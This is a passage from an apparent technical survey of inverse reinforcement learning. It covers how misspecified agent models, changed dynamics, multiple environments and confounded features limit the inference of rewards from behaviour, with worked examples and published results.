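| Shaped | 10 | 9.9 | 18 |

An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 can't tell these two rewards apart and may settle on either. But if the agent's discount factor is really 0.9, it would cross the bridge under the shaped reward and not under the original. If the potential is large enough, the added part of the reward outweighs everything else, and reversing the potential's sign gives a second reward that is nearly the opposite of the first. Both fit the behaviour, but at least one of them must be at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true reward.

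The theorem holds however close the two discount factors are, but a smaller gap requires a larger potential. If the observer assumes 0.901 instead of 0.9, a potential of 100 adds only 0.1 to the value of the bridge route, too little to change the agent's choice. A potential of 10,000 is enough, but the observer would then have to believe that the reward is 9,010 for stepping onto the bridge and −9,990 for leaving it.

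Skalse and Abate prove the same limit of 0.5 for an observer who is wrong about the dynamics the agent plans with. In one of their examples, an agent walks on a slippery grid. When it chooses to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward that fits their description gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If moves to the left earn the same amounts with the signs reversed, the agent behaves identically under both rewards. An observer who thinks the floor has good grip expects only straight moves when the agent chooses right or left, and so believes that going right earns more under the first reward and going left earns more under the second.

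A small error in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred preference, even if the observer is right about everything else. At the junction from earlier sections, with β = 1, the agent chooses A on 50.25% of its visits if the reward is 0.01 for A and 0 for B. Swapping the rewards lowers this to 49.75%. The two reward functions are as far apart as possible under STARC, but the behaviour differs by only half a percentage point. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in any model where small changes to the reward cause only small changes in behaviour, which includes the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models.

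Ruling out weak preferences would solve this problem. If the observer knew that the rewards for A and B differed by at least 1, the agent would have to choose A on at least 73% of its visits or at most 27%, and a small error could not move the rate from one range to the other. Ruling out small rewards would not be enough, because rewards of 100.01 and 100 produce the same behaviour as 0.01 and 0.

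### When errors stay in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ and measure the squared distance between the true and inferred values. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's real policy and the assumed one, averaged over the states the agent visits. Their main theorem is

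average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

Halving the model's divergence therefore halves the bound on the squared error, which lowers the bound on the error itself by about 30%.

The constant c comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, to curve downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. Hong and colleagues give the example that if someone already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, a higher reward for chocolate should never make them switch to vanilla.

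At the junction, let θ be the difference between the two rewards. With β = 1, the curvature is the probability of A times the probability of B. If θ lies between −1 and 1, c is about 0.2 and the multiplier 2/c is about 10. If θ can be as large as 5, c falls to about 0.007 and the multiplier rises to about 300. The guarantee is weakest for agents who almost always choose the better option, because a tiny change in their behaviour implies a large change in reward.

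Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor causes:

divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × R_max × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

R_max is the largest absolute value a reward can take. With two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 when the agent uses 0.9 gets a bound of 360 on the divergence, which is far too large to be useful. The formula guarantees that the divergence goes to zero as the two discount factors approach each other, but not that it is small for realistic mistakes.

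Their own negative result applies when actions are continuous. For any record of behaviour, they can construct an agent whose policy is as close as they like to the assumed one, but for which the squared error is more than half the largest possible. This agent is biased towards exactly the recorded actions, in ranges so narrow that its policy barely changes overall. Real agents are unlikely to have biases that match the observer's data in this way, and log-concavity rules out such biases.

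In experiments by Hong and colleagues, when the observer's model of the agent was slightly wrong, the inferred reward was also only slightly wrong. Some of the agents were simulated and moved through grids where 30% of moves did not go as intended. They could stop at a waypoint for a reward of 1 or go on past lava to a goal with a larger reward, which the observer had to infer. Some of these agents underestimated the risk and others undervalued future rewards. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then changed the observer's model in steps from near-perfect play to this human policy. The error in the inferred position fell as the model improved, and no small error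 in the model led to a large error in the position.

These findings are compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems because the two groups allow different rewards. Skalse and Abate let the reward be any function and look for the worst case. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, and each of their experiments had one unknown number. An observer who estimates only the reward for reaching the shop can't conclude that the agent gets 99 for stepping onto the bridge.

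Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate rewards can remove their counterexamples. For instance, if the observer knows that only a single transition carries reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are optimal. But the restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it, and the behaviour may not show whether it does. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues' measure can treat two opposite rewards as close, and that nobody knows how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails. Hong and colleagues' results are most relevant to an observer who already knows the form of the reward and needs to estimate a few parameters, while Skalse and Abate's theorems are closer to the situation of someone asking what an unfamiliar agent wants.

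### Biases that reveal the reward

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how much a better model of the agent helps. They simulated agents with systematic biases by changing the calculation that gives each state its value. An optimistic agent, for example, multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × the value of that outcome) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Other agents cared only about the near future, misjudged their control over chance events or judged an experience by its best moment.

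The agents acted in 20 random environments with ten states and two actions each. The observer used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each of 64 possible rewards from up to 30 steps of behaviour. When the observer knew the agent's exact bias, every type of bias except one made the true reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did, at least at some strength. The exception was a distorted sense of the size of gains and losses. Optimism with ω = 3.16 made the true reward easiest to infer.

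For example, a rational driver who plans far ahead may take the same path whether or not they care about speed, since that path is best either way. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they care about speed and stays in lane if they don't. An observer can therefore infer this preference from the short-sighted driver's behaviour but not from the rational driver's.

The same biases harm the inference if the observer doesn't know about them. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased agent as merely noisy could give worse results than ignoring its behaviour and keeping the prior. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one who assumed noise. This is encouraging for anyone with good psychological evidence about the agent, but here the experimenters told the observers the type of bias.

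### Learning the biases from behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that an observer cannot learn both an agent's biases and its reward from the same behaviour without further assumptions. They describe an agent as a reward and a *planner*, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. Behaviour reveals only the policy that the two produce together, and for any reward there is some planner that would turn it into that policy.

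At the junction, if β is 1, an agent that goes to A on 73% of its visits prefers A by about 1. If β is −1, the agent tends to choose what it likes less, and the same visits imply that it prefers B by about 1. Both explanations assign the same probability to every choice, here and in other environments, so watching the agent in more environments doesn't help to tell them apart.

Most people would reject the second explanation as far-fetched, and a natural way to justify this is *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They then construct three explanations that fit any policy and are nearly as simple as possible:

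- The agent follows a fixed rule whatever its reward is, and its reward is zero everywhere.
- The agent maximises its immediate reward, and gets 1 for whatever action it in fact takes.
- The agent minimises its immediate reward, and gets −1 for whatever action it in fact takes.

The reward in the second explanation is also Lazzati and Metelli's centroid for an optimal agent from the last section.

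The proof starts with a program for the simplest planner and reward that fit the behaviour. Adding a step that applies the planner to the reward turns this into a program for the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three explanations above, so none of them can be much longer than the simplest explanation. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back also takes only a few lines, so the opposite of the true reward is about as simple as the true reward. The proof assumes a programming language in which these steps are short, since someone could design a language that gives the true explanation a one-character name.

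Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity can't rule out these bad explanations. They only conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the bad ones. To support this, they point out how much detail an account of human bias needs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already contains this detail, so they also have to argue that the true explanation needs more information than the policy. Their evidence is that people from different cultures disagree about which parts of behaviour count as irrational, and that people even disagree with their own earlier judgements.

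The conjecture is less plausible for a simple artificial agent. The shortest program that produces a chess engine's moves may well consist of the search procedure and scoring rule the engine actually uses. The true explanation would then be roughly tied for simplest, so the observer still couldn't use Occam's razor to tell whether the engine's goal is to win or whether its goal is to lose and it is failing.

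All this matters to an observer who wants to help the agent, but one who only wants to predict the agent's behaviour can ignore it, because every explanation gives the same predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, if every reward remains possible, any policy the helper chooses will have, under some reward, at least half the largest possible regret.

They propose adding *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People routinely infer each other's wishes and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. The standard models also make one by requiring β to be positive.

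Evidence from inside the agent can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand, Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his manner, that she will probably lose. Opposite rewards can therefore explain the same action. Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head would see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But they would first have to know which part of the procedure represents the cards, and that requires interpretation too.

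In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases from data in practice. According to Hong and colleagues, the approach learned general biases from demonstrations across similar tasks. Skalse and Abate add that it learned the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases is difficult without prior knowledge about the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar method as a promising first try. It starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. The starting point is a normative assumption because it favours planners that resemble rational ones over planners that do the opposite of what rational ones would do.

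### Inferring the reward and the agent's beliefs together

A narrower version of the problem assumes that the agent plans well but may have false beliefs about the dynamics. Even then, its behaviour alone can't determine both its beliefs and its reward. Suppose an agent values a place at 10, has a discount factor of 0.9 and believes a path will get it there half the time. If failure is worth nothing, taking the path is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5. If the agent instead believes the path works 90% of the time but assigns the walk a reward of −3.6, taking the path is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 3.6, which is also 4.5. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that for any change in the agent's supposed beliefs, some change in the reward R(s, a) leaves its behaviour the same.

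They deal with this by adding a prior that favours accurate beliefs. Their method looks for the reward and beliefs that maximise

average of [log π(a | s) + λ log P̂(s′ | s, a)]

over the recorded transitions. The first term measures how well the reward and beliefs explain the agent's actions. The second measures how well the believed dynamics P̂ predict what really happened next. A large λ means that the observer expects the agent to understand its environment well.

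They tested this on a five-by-five grid where the expert walked to the top right corner, using 100 demonstrations of 50 steps. The true reward put all its weight on that corner. With λ = 0.001, the method put only 21% of the weight there and inferred that the expert believed in impossible diagonal shortcuts towards the goal. It put 43% there with λ = 0.5 and 41% with λ = 10. A method that first estimated the dynamics from the record and then inferred the reward put 36% there, so the gain from estimating both together was modest.

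Wei and colleagues also tested two versions of their method on simulated robots, with ten expert demonstrations and a larger record of other behaviour. Their versions outperformed earlier methods in six of nine settings. This is evidence that the method imitates experts well, but not that it can detect false beliefs, because the experts were skilled and the chosen settings favoured accurate dynamics. They leave biased demonstrators to future work. For such demonstrators, the choice of λ would matter a great deal, and the observer would need evidence besides the behaviour to choose it.

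More recent methods that report uncertainty about the reward, such as those of Bajgar and colleagues (2026) and Lazzati and Metelli (2025), don't remove this need, because they calculate the uncertainty under an assumed model of the agent. In the example at the start of this section, an observer who is certain that the discount factor is 0.99 would report an interval around 1.03. More demonstrations would narrow the interval, which would soon exclude the true value of 1.37.

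## When the environment's dynamics change

An inferred reward should still apply when the same actions have new consequences. At the junction from the earlier sections, the agent goes left to A on 73% of its visits and right to B on the rest, which fits rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B if β = 1. Now suppose someone rebuilds the road so that going left leads to A half the time and otherwise to C, where the agent has never been. The prediction depends on what the observer thinks the agent was after:

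| Inferred reward | Value of left minus value of right | Predicted share of left turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for A, 0 for B, 0 for C | 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 for A, 0 for B, −3 for C | −1 | 27% |
| 1 for the action "left" | 1 | 73% |

All three rewards fit the original behaviour perfectly, but the reward for turning left predicts only what a copied policy would do. The observer can plan with a reward for places, although demonstrations from the old junction provide no evidence about C. To decide whether the agent values A or turning left, the observer can either make an assumption or watch the agent under other dynamics.

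### How old dynamics get into a reward

A reward for actions can also contain information about where those actions used to lead. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to potential shaping, which is harmless in the original environment. Suppose that action a in state s always leads to the state T(s, a). A shaped reward for states and actions is then

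r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

This formula depends on the old dynamics T. If the dynamics change and the reward does not, the added terms no longer cancel along a path, and the best policy may change.

In the shop example, with a discount factor of 0.9, shaping turned a reward of 10 for reaching the shop into 4.5 for stepping onto the bridge and 5 for going on to the shop. Suppose there is also a three-step detour to the shop, worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and the bridge is then gated off, so an agent that tries to step onto it stays at home. Under the true reward, the agent should take the detour. But the shaped reward still gives 4.5 for each attempt to step onto the bridge. Repeated forever, these attempts have a discounted total of 45, so a planner that uses the shaped reward will keep trying the bridge and never take the detour.

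This wouldn't happen if the shaped reward also depended on the next state, because an attempt that ended at home would then earn 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. But the demonstrations don't constrain the reward for an outcome that never happened in them, such as failing to get onto the bridge.

### Adversarial IRL

Fu and colleagues deal with this by letting the reward depend only on the state. Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), trains a policy and a classifier against each other:

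1. The current policy acts in the training environment.
2. The classifier learns to tell the expert's steps from the policy's. Its estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert has the form D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f is a learned function and π is the current policy.
3. The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). This is f plus the usual bonus for randomising.

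The process repeats until the classifier can't tell the two apart and gives every step a probability of one half. At that point f must equal the logarithm of the expert's action probability. If f can be any function of states and actions, the result is therefore just the expert's policy in another form, like the reward centroid for a maximum causal entropy agent. To prevent this, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

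f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward and h is a potential that can account for any shaping. If actions have deterministic outcomes and the true reward depends only on the state, g converges to the true reward and h to the expert's value function, each up to a constant. The observer then discards h and uses g to plan in the new environment.

The restriction works because shaping usually depends on where an action leads. For a shaped reward to depend only on the current state, the expected potential of the next state must be the same whatever the agent does. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, and states joined by a chain of links also count as linked. If all states are linked, the potential must be the same everywhere, so shaping can only add a constant to the reward. For example, in a grid where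 the agent can stay put, every square is linked to its neighbours, so the whole grid is linked.

The condition fails for an agent whose shifts alternate between day and night whatever it does. Adding c to the reward in every day state and subtracting c/γ in every night state doesn't affect its choices, because after discounting, each night's subtraction cancels the previous day's addition. If new dynamics let the agent work two days in a row, the original and modified rewards would lead to different behaviour.

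Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that links between states are not enough to identify an agent's reward. If an agent has only one action, which can lead to any state by chance, all its states are linked, but its behaviour reveals nothing about its reward. They prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient if outcomes are certain, or if each state offers as many sufficiently different actions as there are possible next states.

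AIRL also needs the true reward to depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues give a partial check, a set of equations that has a solution only if some state-only reward explains the observed policy. The equations usually outnumber the unknowns, so an agent whose reward also depends on its actions will usually fail the check. But the check doesn't help at the junction, because rewards for A and B can explain any split between left and right.

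Fu and colleagues tested AIRL in random environments with 16 states. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and a new policy trained on that reward was optimal after they changed the dynamics. When the learned reward depended on both states and actions, the new policy was only slightly better than acting at random. They then moved the opening in a maze wall from the left to the right. Agents trained with state-only AIRL were the only ones that reached the goal consistently, while the others headed for the old, blocked path.

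In the hardest test, the expert was a simulated four-legged robot that ran forwards, and the new robot had two disabled, shrunken front legs. Using the reward inferred by state-only AIRL, the new robot learned to turn and crawl with its back legs, scoring 130. A policy from GAIL, a related method that learns to imitate without recovering a reward, scored −59. Training directly on the true reward gave 316, so the inferred reward transferred, but the resulting score was well below what was possible. The restriction can also lower scores when the environment doesn't change. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, state-only AIRL scored 892 in the original environment, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version.

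### How much a mismatch can cost

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, calculate how much a learner can lose if its expert acted under different dynamics. They compare two learners in the same environment, both of which try to visit each state as often as their expert did. One learner's expert acted in that environment. The other's acted somewhere with different dynamics, and the learner doesn't know those dynamics. The true returns of the two learners differ by at most

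γR_max / (1 − γ)² × d

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. To find d, take each state and action, add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the next states, and use the largest total.

Viano and colleagues show that this bound is tight, but it is informative only for small changes. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, two returns can differ by at most 20, and the bound is 90d. The bound therefore rules nothing out once d reaches about 0.22, where some action has a different outcome 11% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, that limit falls from 11% to about 1%. The rebuilt junction changes the outcome of going left 50% of the time, far above both limits. The bound also leaves out whatever the better-placed learner loses compared with the best policy.

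If the expert's dynamics are unknown, each guess about them leads to a different inferred reward, with no way to tell which is right. Viano and colleagues therefore train a policy to do reasonably well under a range of dynamics, using an opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst available move. In their experiments this policy was more stable than one from standard maximum causal entropy IRL, but the gain comes from cautious behaviour, not from a better estimate of the expert's reward.

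### Demonstrations from two environments

An observer who can watch the same agent under different dynamics needs fewer assumptions. Suppose the agent at the junction gets a reward of a for reaching A rather than B, and a reward of m for turning left, wherever that leads. At the original junction, the log odds of going left are m + a, which equals 1. If someone swaps the roads so that left leads to B, the log odds become m − a. If the agent now goes left on 27% of its visits, the log odds are −1, so a = 1 and m = 0, and it values only reaching A. If it still goes left on 73% of its visits, then a = 0 and m = 1, and it values only turning left. If it goes left half the time, a and m are both 0.5.

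Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for maximum causal entropy agents. In a single environment, the rewards that fit a policy π are exactly those of the form

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where v can give any number to each state. A second environment has its own policy, dynamics and v, but the reward must be the same. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for every state and action, with two unknowns for every state. If the environments are different enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant.

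Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a computable test for whether two environments are different enough. The coefficient matrix of these equations must have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. On a five-by-five grid with five actions, there are 125 equations and 50 unknowns, so the rank must be 49. The rank is one less than the number of unknowns because behaviour cannot reveal a constant added to the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses shaping to describe when the reward remains ambiguous. This happens if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward in both.

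Even under the same dynamics, observing a patient agent and an impatient one with the same reward can be enough to identify that reward, if their actions have sufficiently varied effects. Rolland and colleagues show that the exact condition is the same as for identifying a state-only reward from a single agent.

But some rewards can't be identified no matter how many environments the observer uses. If the state includes something that changes independently of the agent and of everything else in the state, such as the weather, the agent's choices can't show whether it likes sunshine. This doesn't matter while the weather stays outside the agent's control, but it would if the agent could travel somewhere sunnier. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition, under which a reward that fits two experts' behaviour leads to an optimal policy in a particular third environment, even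 though the reward can't be identified.

All these results assume that the reward is the same in every environment. But an animal might want different things in summer and winter, and an observer who pooled the two seasons could infer a reward that applies in neither. Two visits to the junction can't test the assumption, because some combination of a and m fits any two results. A third environment could test it, because there might be no combination that fits all three results.

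### How different is different enough

The rank test gives only a yes or a no, but with a finite record it also matters how much the two versions differ. Suppose that in the second version of the junction each road leads to the wrong place 1% of the time. The log odds of going left are then m + 0.98a, so the observer estimates a by multiplying the difference between the two log odds by 50. With 10,000 visits to each version, that difference has a standard error of about 0.03, which gives an error of about 1.6 in a, larger than the preference the observer wants to measure. If the second version swaps the roads instead, the error is about 0.016, although the rank test accepts both pairs of versions.

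Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which this makes transfer fail. There are two states, and an expert earns 1 for being in one of them. In one environment its actions have no effect on where it goes, and in the other a single action has a tiny effect. The two environments pass the rank test, but the expert has so little control in either that its behaviour fits the opposite reward almost as well. In a new environment where its actions do matter, an agent with the opposite reward loses 4.81, on a scale where earning 1 at every step is worth 10.

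The difference between two environments can be measured with angles. Each possible reward function is a point in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. The rewards that fit the behaviour in one environment form a flat sheet in this space, and the rewards that fit both environments lie where the two sheets meet. With limited data, each sheet has some thickness. The overlap is small if the sheets cross at a steep angle, but if they are nearly parallel, it extends to rewards far from the true one.

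In many dimensions, two sheets have several such angles, called *principal angles*. The smallest is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward changes nothing in either environment. The second smallest, θ₂, determines how well the pair of environments identifies the rest of the reward. Suppose that each expert falls short of optimal behaviour for the inferred reward by at most ε. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the regret under any dynamics at all is then at most

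ε / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

where η and σ depend on the environment and on how noisy the agents are. For small angles, halving θ₂ makes the bound four times as large.

The bound's constants are too large for a useful estimate of how many demonstrations an observer needs. With the usual entropy bonus, β = 1, rewards up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, one factor in the bound is e²⁰, or about 485 million. This factor grows as the agent becomes less noisy. The bound is more useful for choosing which environments to combine. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid where one expert faced a north wind and another an east wind. Stronger winds made the environments more different and increased θ₂. The inferred reward then transferred better, both to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid where each command had the effect of a different command.

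They also prove that a reward inferred from a single expert in one environment transfers approximately to nearby dynamics. The error depends on the largest principal angle between the old and new environments, which is small when the dynamics change only slightly.

### Choosing which dynamics to observe

In a laboratory or a simulator, changing the dynamics may be easy while demonstrations are hard to collect. Villin and colleagues developed a method for deciding which dynamics to use next. The observer has a fixed list of possible dynamics and knows the features that make up the reward, but not their weights. In each round, the observer picks dynamics from the list, watches the expert act under them and updates the estimated weights.

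The method calculates how much each possible change in the weights would alter the best policy under each of the dynamics. The expert's behaviour is informative about changes that would alter the policy a lot, but no number of demonstrations can reveal a change that would leave the policy the same under those dynamics. The method then picks the dynamics that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. For example, after many visits to the original junction, the observer knows m + a precisely but knows nothing about m − a, so the method would choose the swapped roads.

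These calculations depend on the true weights, which the observer doesn't know, and a poor early estimate could lead the method to a poor choice. It therefore starts with a warm-up phase that goes through the list in order, and only then begins to choose. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Villin and colleagues prove that the regret under new dynamics P is at most

d⋆d_U / N + g(P)B²

where N is the total number of demonstrations, d_U is the number of independent parts of the reward that the listed dynamics can reveal, and d⋆ is a related number that also reflects noise. In the second term, B limits the size of the weights, and g(P) measures how much the best policy under P depends on parts of the reward that none of the listed dynamics reveal.

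The first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and doesn't grow with the length of the list. The second is a bias that only a better list can reduce. If none of the listed junctions leads to C, even a million demonstrations provide no evidence about the reward there. The second term is zero for dynamics already on the list.

Villin and colleagues tested the method in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each list had ten sets of dynamics, and each method received 100 demonstrations. In a *uniformly diverse* list, rewards transfer about equally badly between any two sets of dynamics. In an *arbitrarily diverse* list, some are similar and others very different. The table gives the worst regret over 1,000 new sets of dynamics, multiplied by 100:

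| Method | Dynamics used for learning | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | chosen from the list | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active selection with warm-up | chosen from the list | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Environment design, an earlier active method | chosen from the list | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| IRL, going through the list in order | all ten | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| RIME, which trains one policy for varied dynamics | several | 4.9 | 24.5 |
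| Behavioural cloning | one | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL | one | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL | one | 26.6 | 96.1 |

When demonstrations came from only one environment, copying the expert's policy worked better on both kinds of list than inferring a reward and planning with it. The usual argument for IRL implies the opposite. One likely reason is that these rewards depended on actions as well as states, so an agent that repeated the expert's actions collected some of the reward even under new dynamics. IRL had to fill in the parts of the reward that the demonstrations left undetermined, and a planner in a new environment may rely on those parts. GAIL did worst, which fits Fu and colleagues' warning that its classifier is unsuitable as a reward because it gives everything the same score after successful training.

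When the list of environments was uniformly diverse, using several of them mattered much more than choosing them cleverly. On the arbitrarily diverse list, active selection reduced the regret by about a third compared with going through the list in order. It mostly chose environments whose dynamics were either similar to many others or very different from all the rest. The version without a warm-up did best, although the proof requires one, so the proof's conditions seem stricter than necessary.

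In a second test, the list had 100 mazes with three goals of different value. Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to reach the same regret as 100 demonstrations taken in list order. It often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the other squares.

These environments were small enough for a computer to list every state and solve each planning problem exactly. The reward was a weighted sum of known features, and the observer knew how noisy the expert was. Villin and colleagues show that assuming the wrong noise level adds an error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal. The method also needs an expert who will perform under whatever dynamics the observer chooses, and it must compute a separate policy for each set of dynamics. Villin and colleagues suggest extending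 the method to neural networks by treating the last hidden layer as the features, but they have not tested this.

### Solving for both environments together

Sometimes the observer already knows which environment the reward is for and has a record of what happens there, but no expert demonstrations from it. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that inferring the reward in the source environment, then treating it as correct when planning in the target environment, passes on an avoidable error. The values computed for the source environment rarely satisfy their defining equations exactly, and any discrepancy carries over into the reward used for planning.

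Their alternative solves the source and target equations as one system. This in effect adds a correction to the target equation that cancels the discrepancy to first order. If the discrepancy has a small size δ, the remainder is roughly of size δ². Errors from limited data about either environment's dynamics remain, and solving the larger joint problem adds statistical error of its own, so the method won't do better in every case.

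Solving the equations together doesn't make the reward any less ambiguous either. Hao and colleagues remove the ambiguity by making an assumption, for example by fixing the reward of one action in every state. If the assumption is wrong, both approaches will transfer the wrong reward.

They tested the method on a simulator of patients with sepsis, with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments. They fixed the reward for giving no treatment. The target environment differed from the source in its dynamics, discount factor and noise level. There were 25,000 episodes from the target but only 2,500 from the source. With the least noisy target policy, the results were:

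| Method | Regret | Squared error in target state values | Squared error in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source first, then target | 0.171 | 83.4 | 5.6 |
| Both together | 0.168 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Source first, then a joint correction | 0.168 | 6.4 | 18.6 |

Solving both together cut the error in the state values by more than 90% but the regret by only about 2%. All three methods chose almost the same treatments and differed mainly in how much return they expected from them, so the joint solution helps much more with forecasting returns than with finding a good policy. The method with the joint correction had the most accurate values here but by far the least accurate reward, so accurate values in the target are poor evidence that the observer has found what the expert wants.

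### When the environment includes other agents

If other agents are present, the observed agent responds partly to their behaviour. Suppose a rival is at A half the time, and A is worth 3 to the agent when free and −1 when the rival is there. The average is 1, so if B is worth 0, the agent goes left on 73% of its visits, as it would if A were always worth 1. If the rival starts to spend 90% of its time at A, the average falls to −0.6 and the agent goes left on 35% of its visits. An agent that values A at 1 whether or not the rival is there would still go left on 73%.

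Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, study this problem for firms that compete over time, where "payoff" means reward. They prove that changes in the dynamics and changes in rivals' policies reveal different things, and that neither can replace the other. New dynamics help to separate immediate payoffs from the value of future states. New rival policies help to separate the payoffs that go with different rival actions. If payoffs can depend on rivals' actions in any way, the observer needs at least two sets of dynamics and at least

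(MB − 1) / (M − 1), rounded up,

rival policies, where M is the number of states and B the number of combinations of rival actions. With two states and two rival actions, that makes three policies. Assuming a simpler form for the payoffs, such as one that depends only on the number of active rivals, reduces the requirement and can make a single set of dynamics sufficient.

Three rivals' policies with market-entry probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 would meet the required number but reveal very little. Liu and Lin calculate how quickly the information decreases as the policies become more alike. If the payoff depends on one rival at a time, a tenth of the variation in the policies means the observer needs about 100 times as much data. If it depends on what two rivals do jointly, the observer needs about 10,000 times as much. Adding more sets of dynamics doesn't change these rates.

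They applied this to American Airlines' decisions about which US routes to serve, with Southwest as the rival. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 combinations of route and quarter in which both airlines appeared, so its behaviour hardly varied. In the main analysis, the data identified 42 of 48 independent parts of the payoff. But even for the best-measured effect of Southwest's presence, the range of plausible values was about six times as wide as the range of behaviour in the data. Making the two ranges equally wide would take about 35 times as much information.

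## When new states and features appear

An inferred reward can also fail when the dynamics stay the same. The agent may encounter a state or feature that was absent from the demonstrations, or two features that always appeared together may now appear separately. The reward can fit every demonstration and still be wrong in these situations, because no demonstration covered them.

### Two features that always occur together

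Suppose that at the junction from the earlier sections, A has a coin lying against a wall and B has neither. The reward is c for a coin plus w for a wall. The agent goes to A on 73% of its visits, so if β = 1,

c + w = 1

The likelihood depends on c and w only through their sum. A million more visits would pin down the sum and reveal nothing about how to divide it. Now suppose someone builds a new junction with a coin but no wall on the left, and a wall but no coin on the right. The log odds of going left are c − w, so the prediction depends entirely on the division:

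| Reward for a coin | Reward for a wall | Visits to A, old junction | Visits to the coin, new junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | −2 | 73% | 99% |

Most algorithms return one answer anyway, and which one they return depends on details unrelated to the agent. Maximum entropy IRL changes each weight in proportion to the gap between the expert's feature count and the model's. Here the gap is the same for both features, so if both weights start at zero, both end at 0.5. But if the observer records a wall as 10 instead of 1, its weight rises ten times as fast and each unit of weight adds ten times as much reward, so the algorithm attributes 99% of the reward to the wall.

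A Bayesian observer at least keeps track of the uncertainty. With independent standard normal priors on c and w, the difference c − w has a standard deviation of 1.41 before the first visit and still has one of 1.41 after the millionth. (A Gaussian process's variance can give a similar warning, but only if its kernel treats both features as relevant.)

Watching the agent at the second junction resolves the ambiguity, as with the swapped roads in the last section, and a small share of visits is enough. If 100 of 10,000 visits were to the new junction, we could use them to estimate c − w with a standard error of about 0.2.

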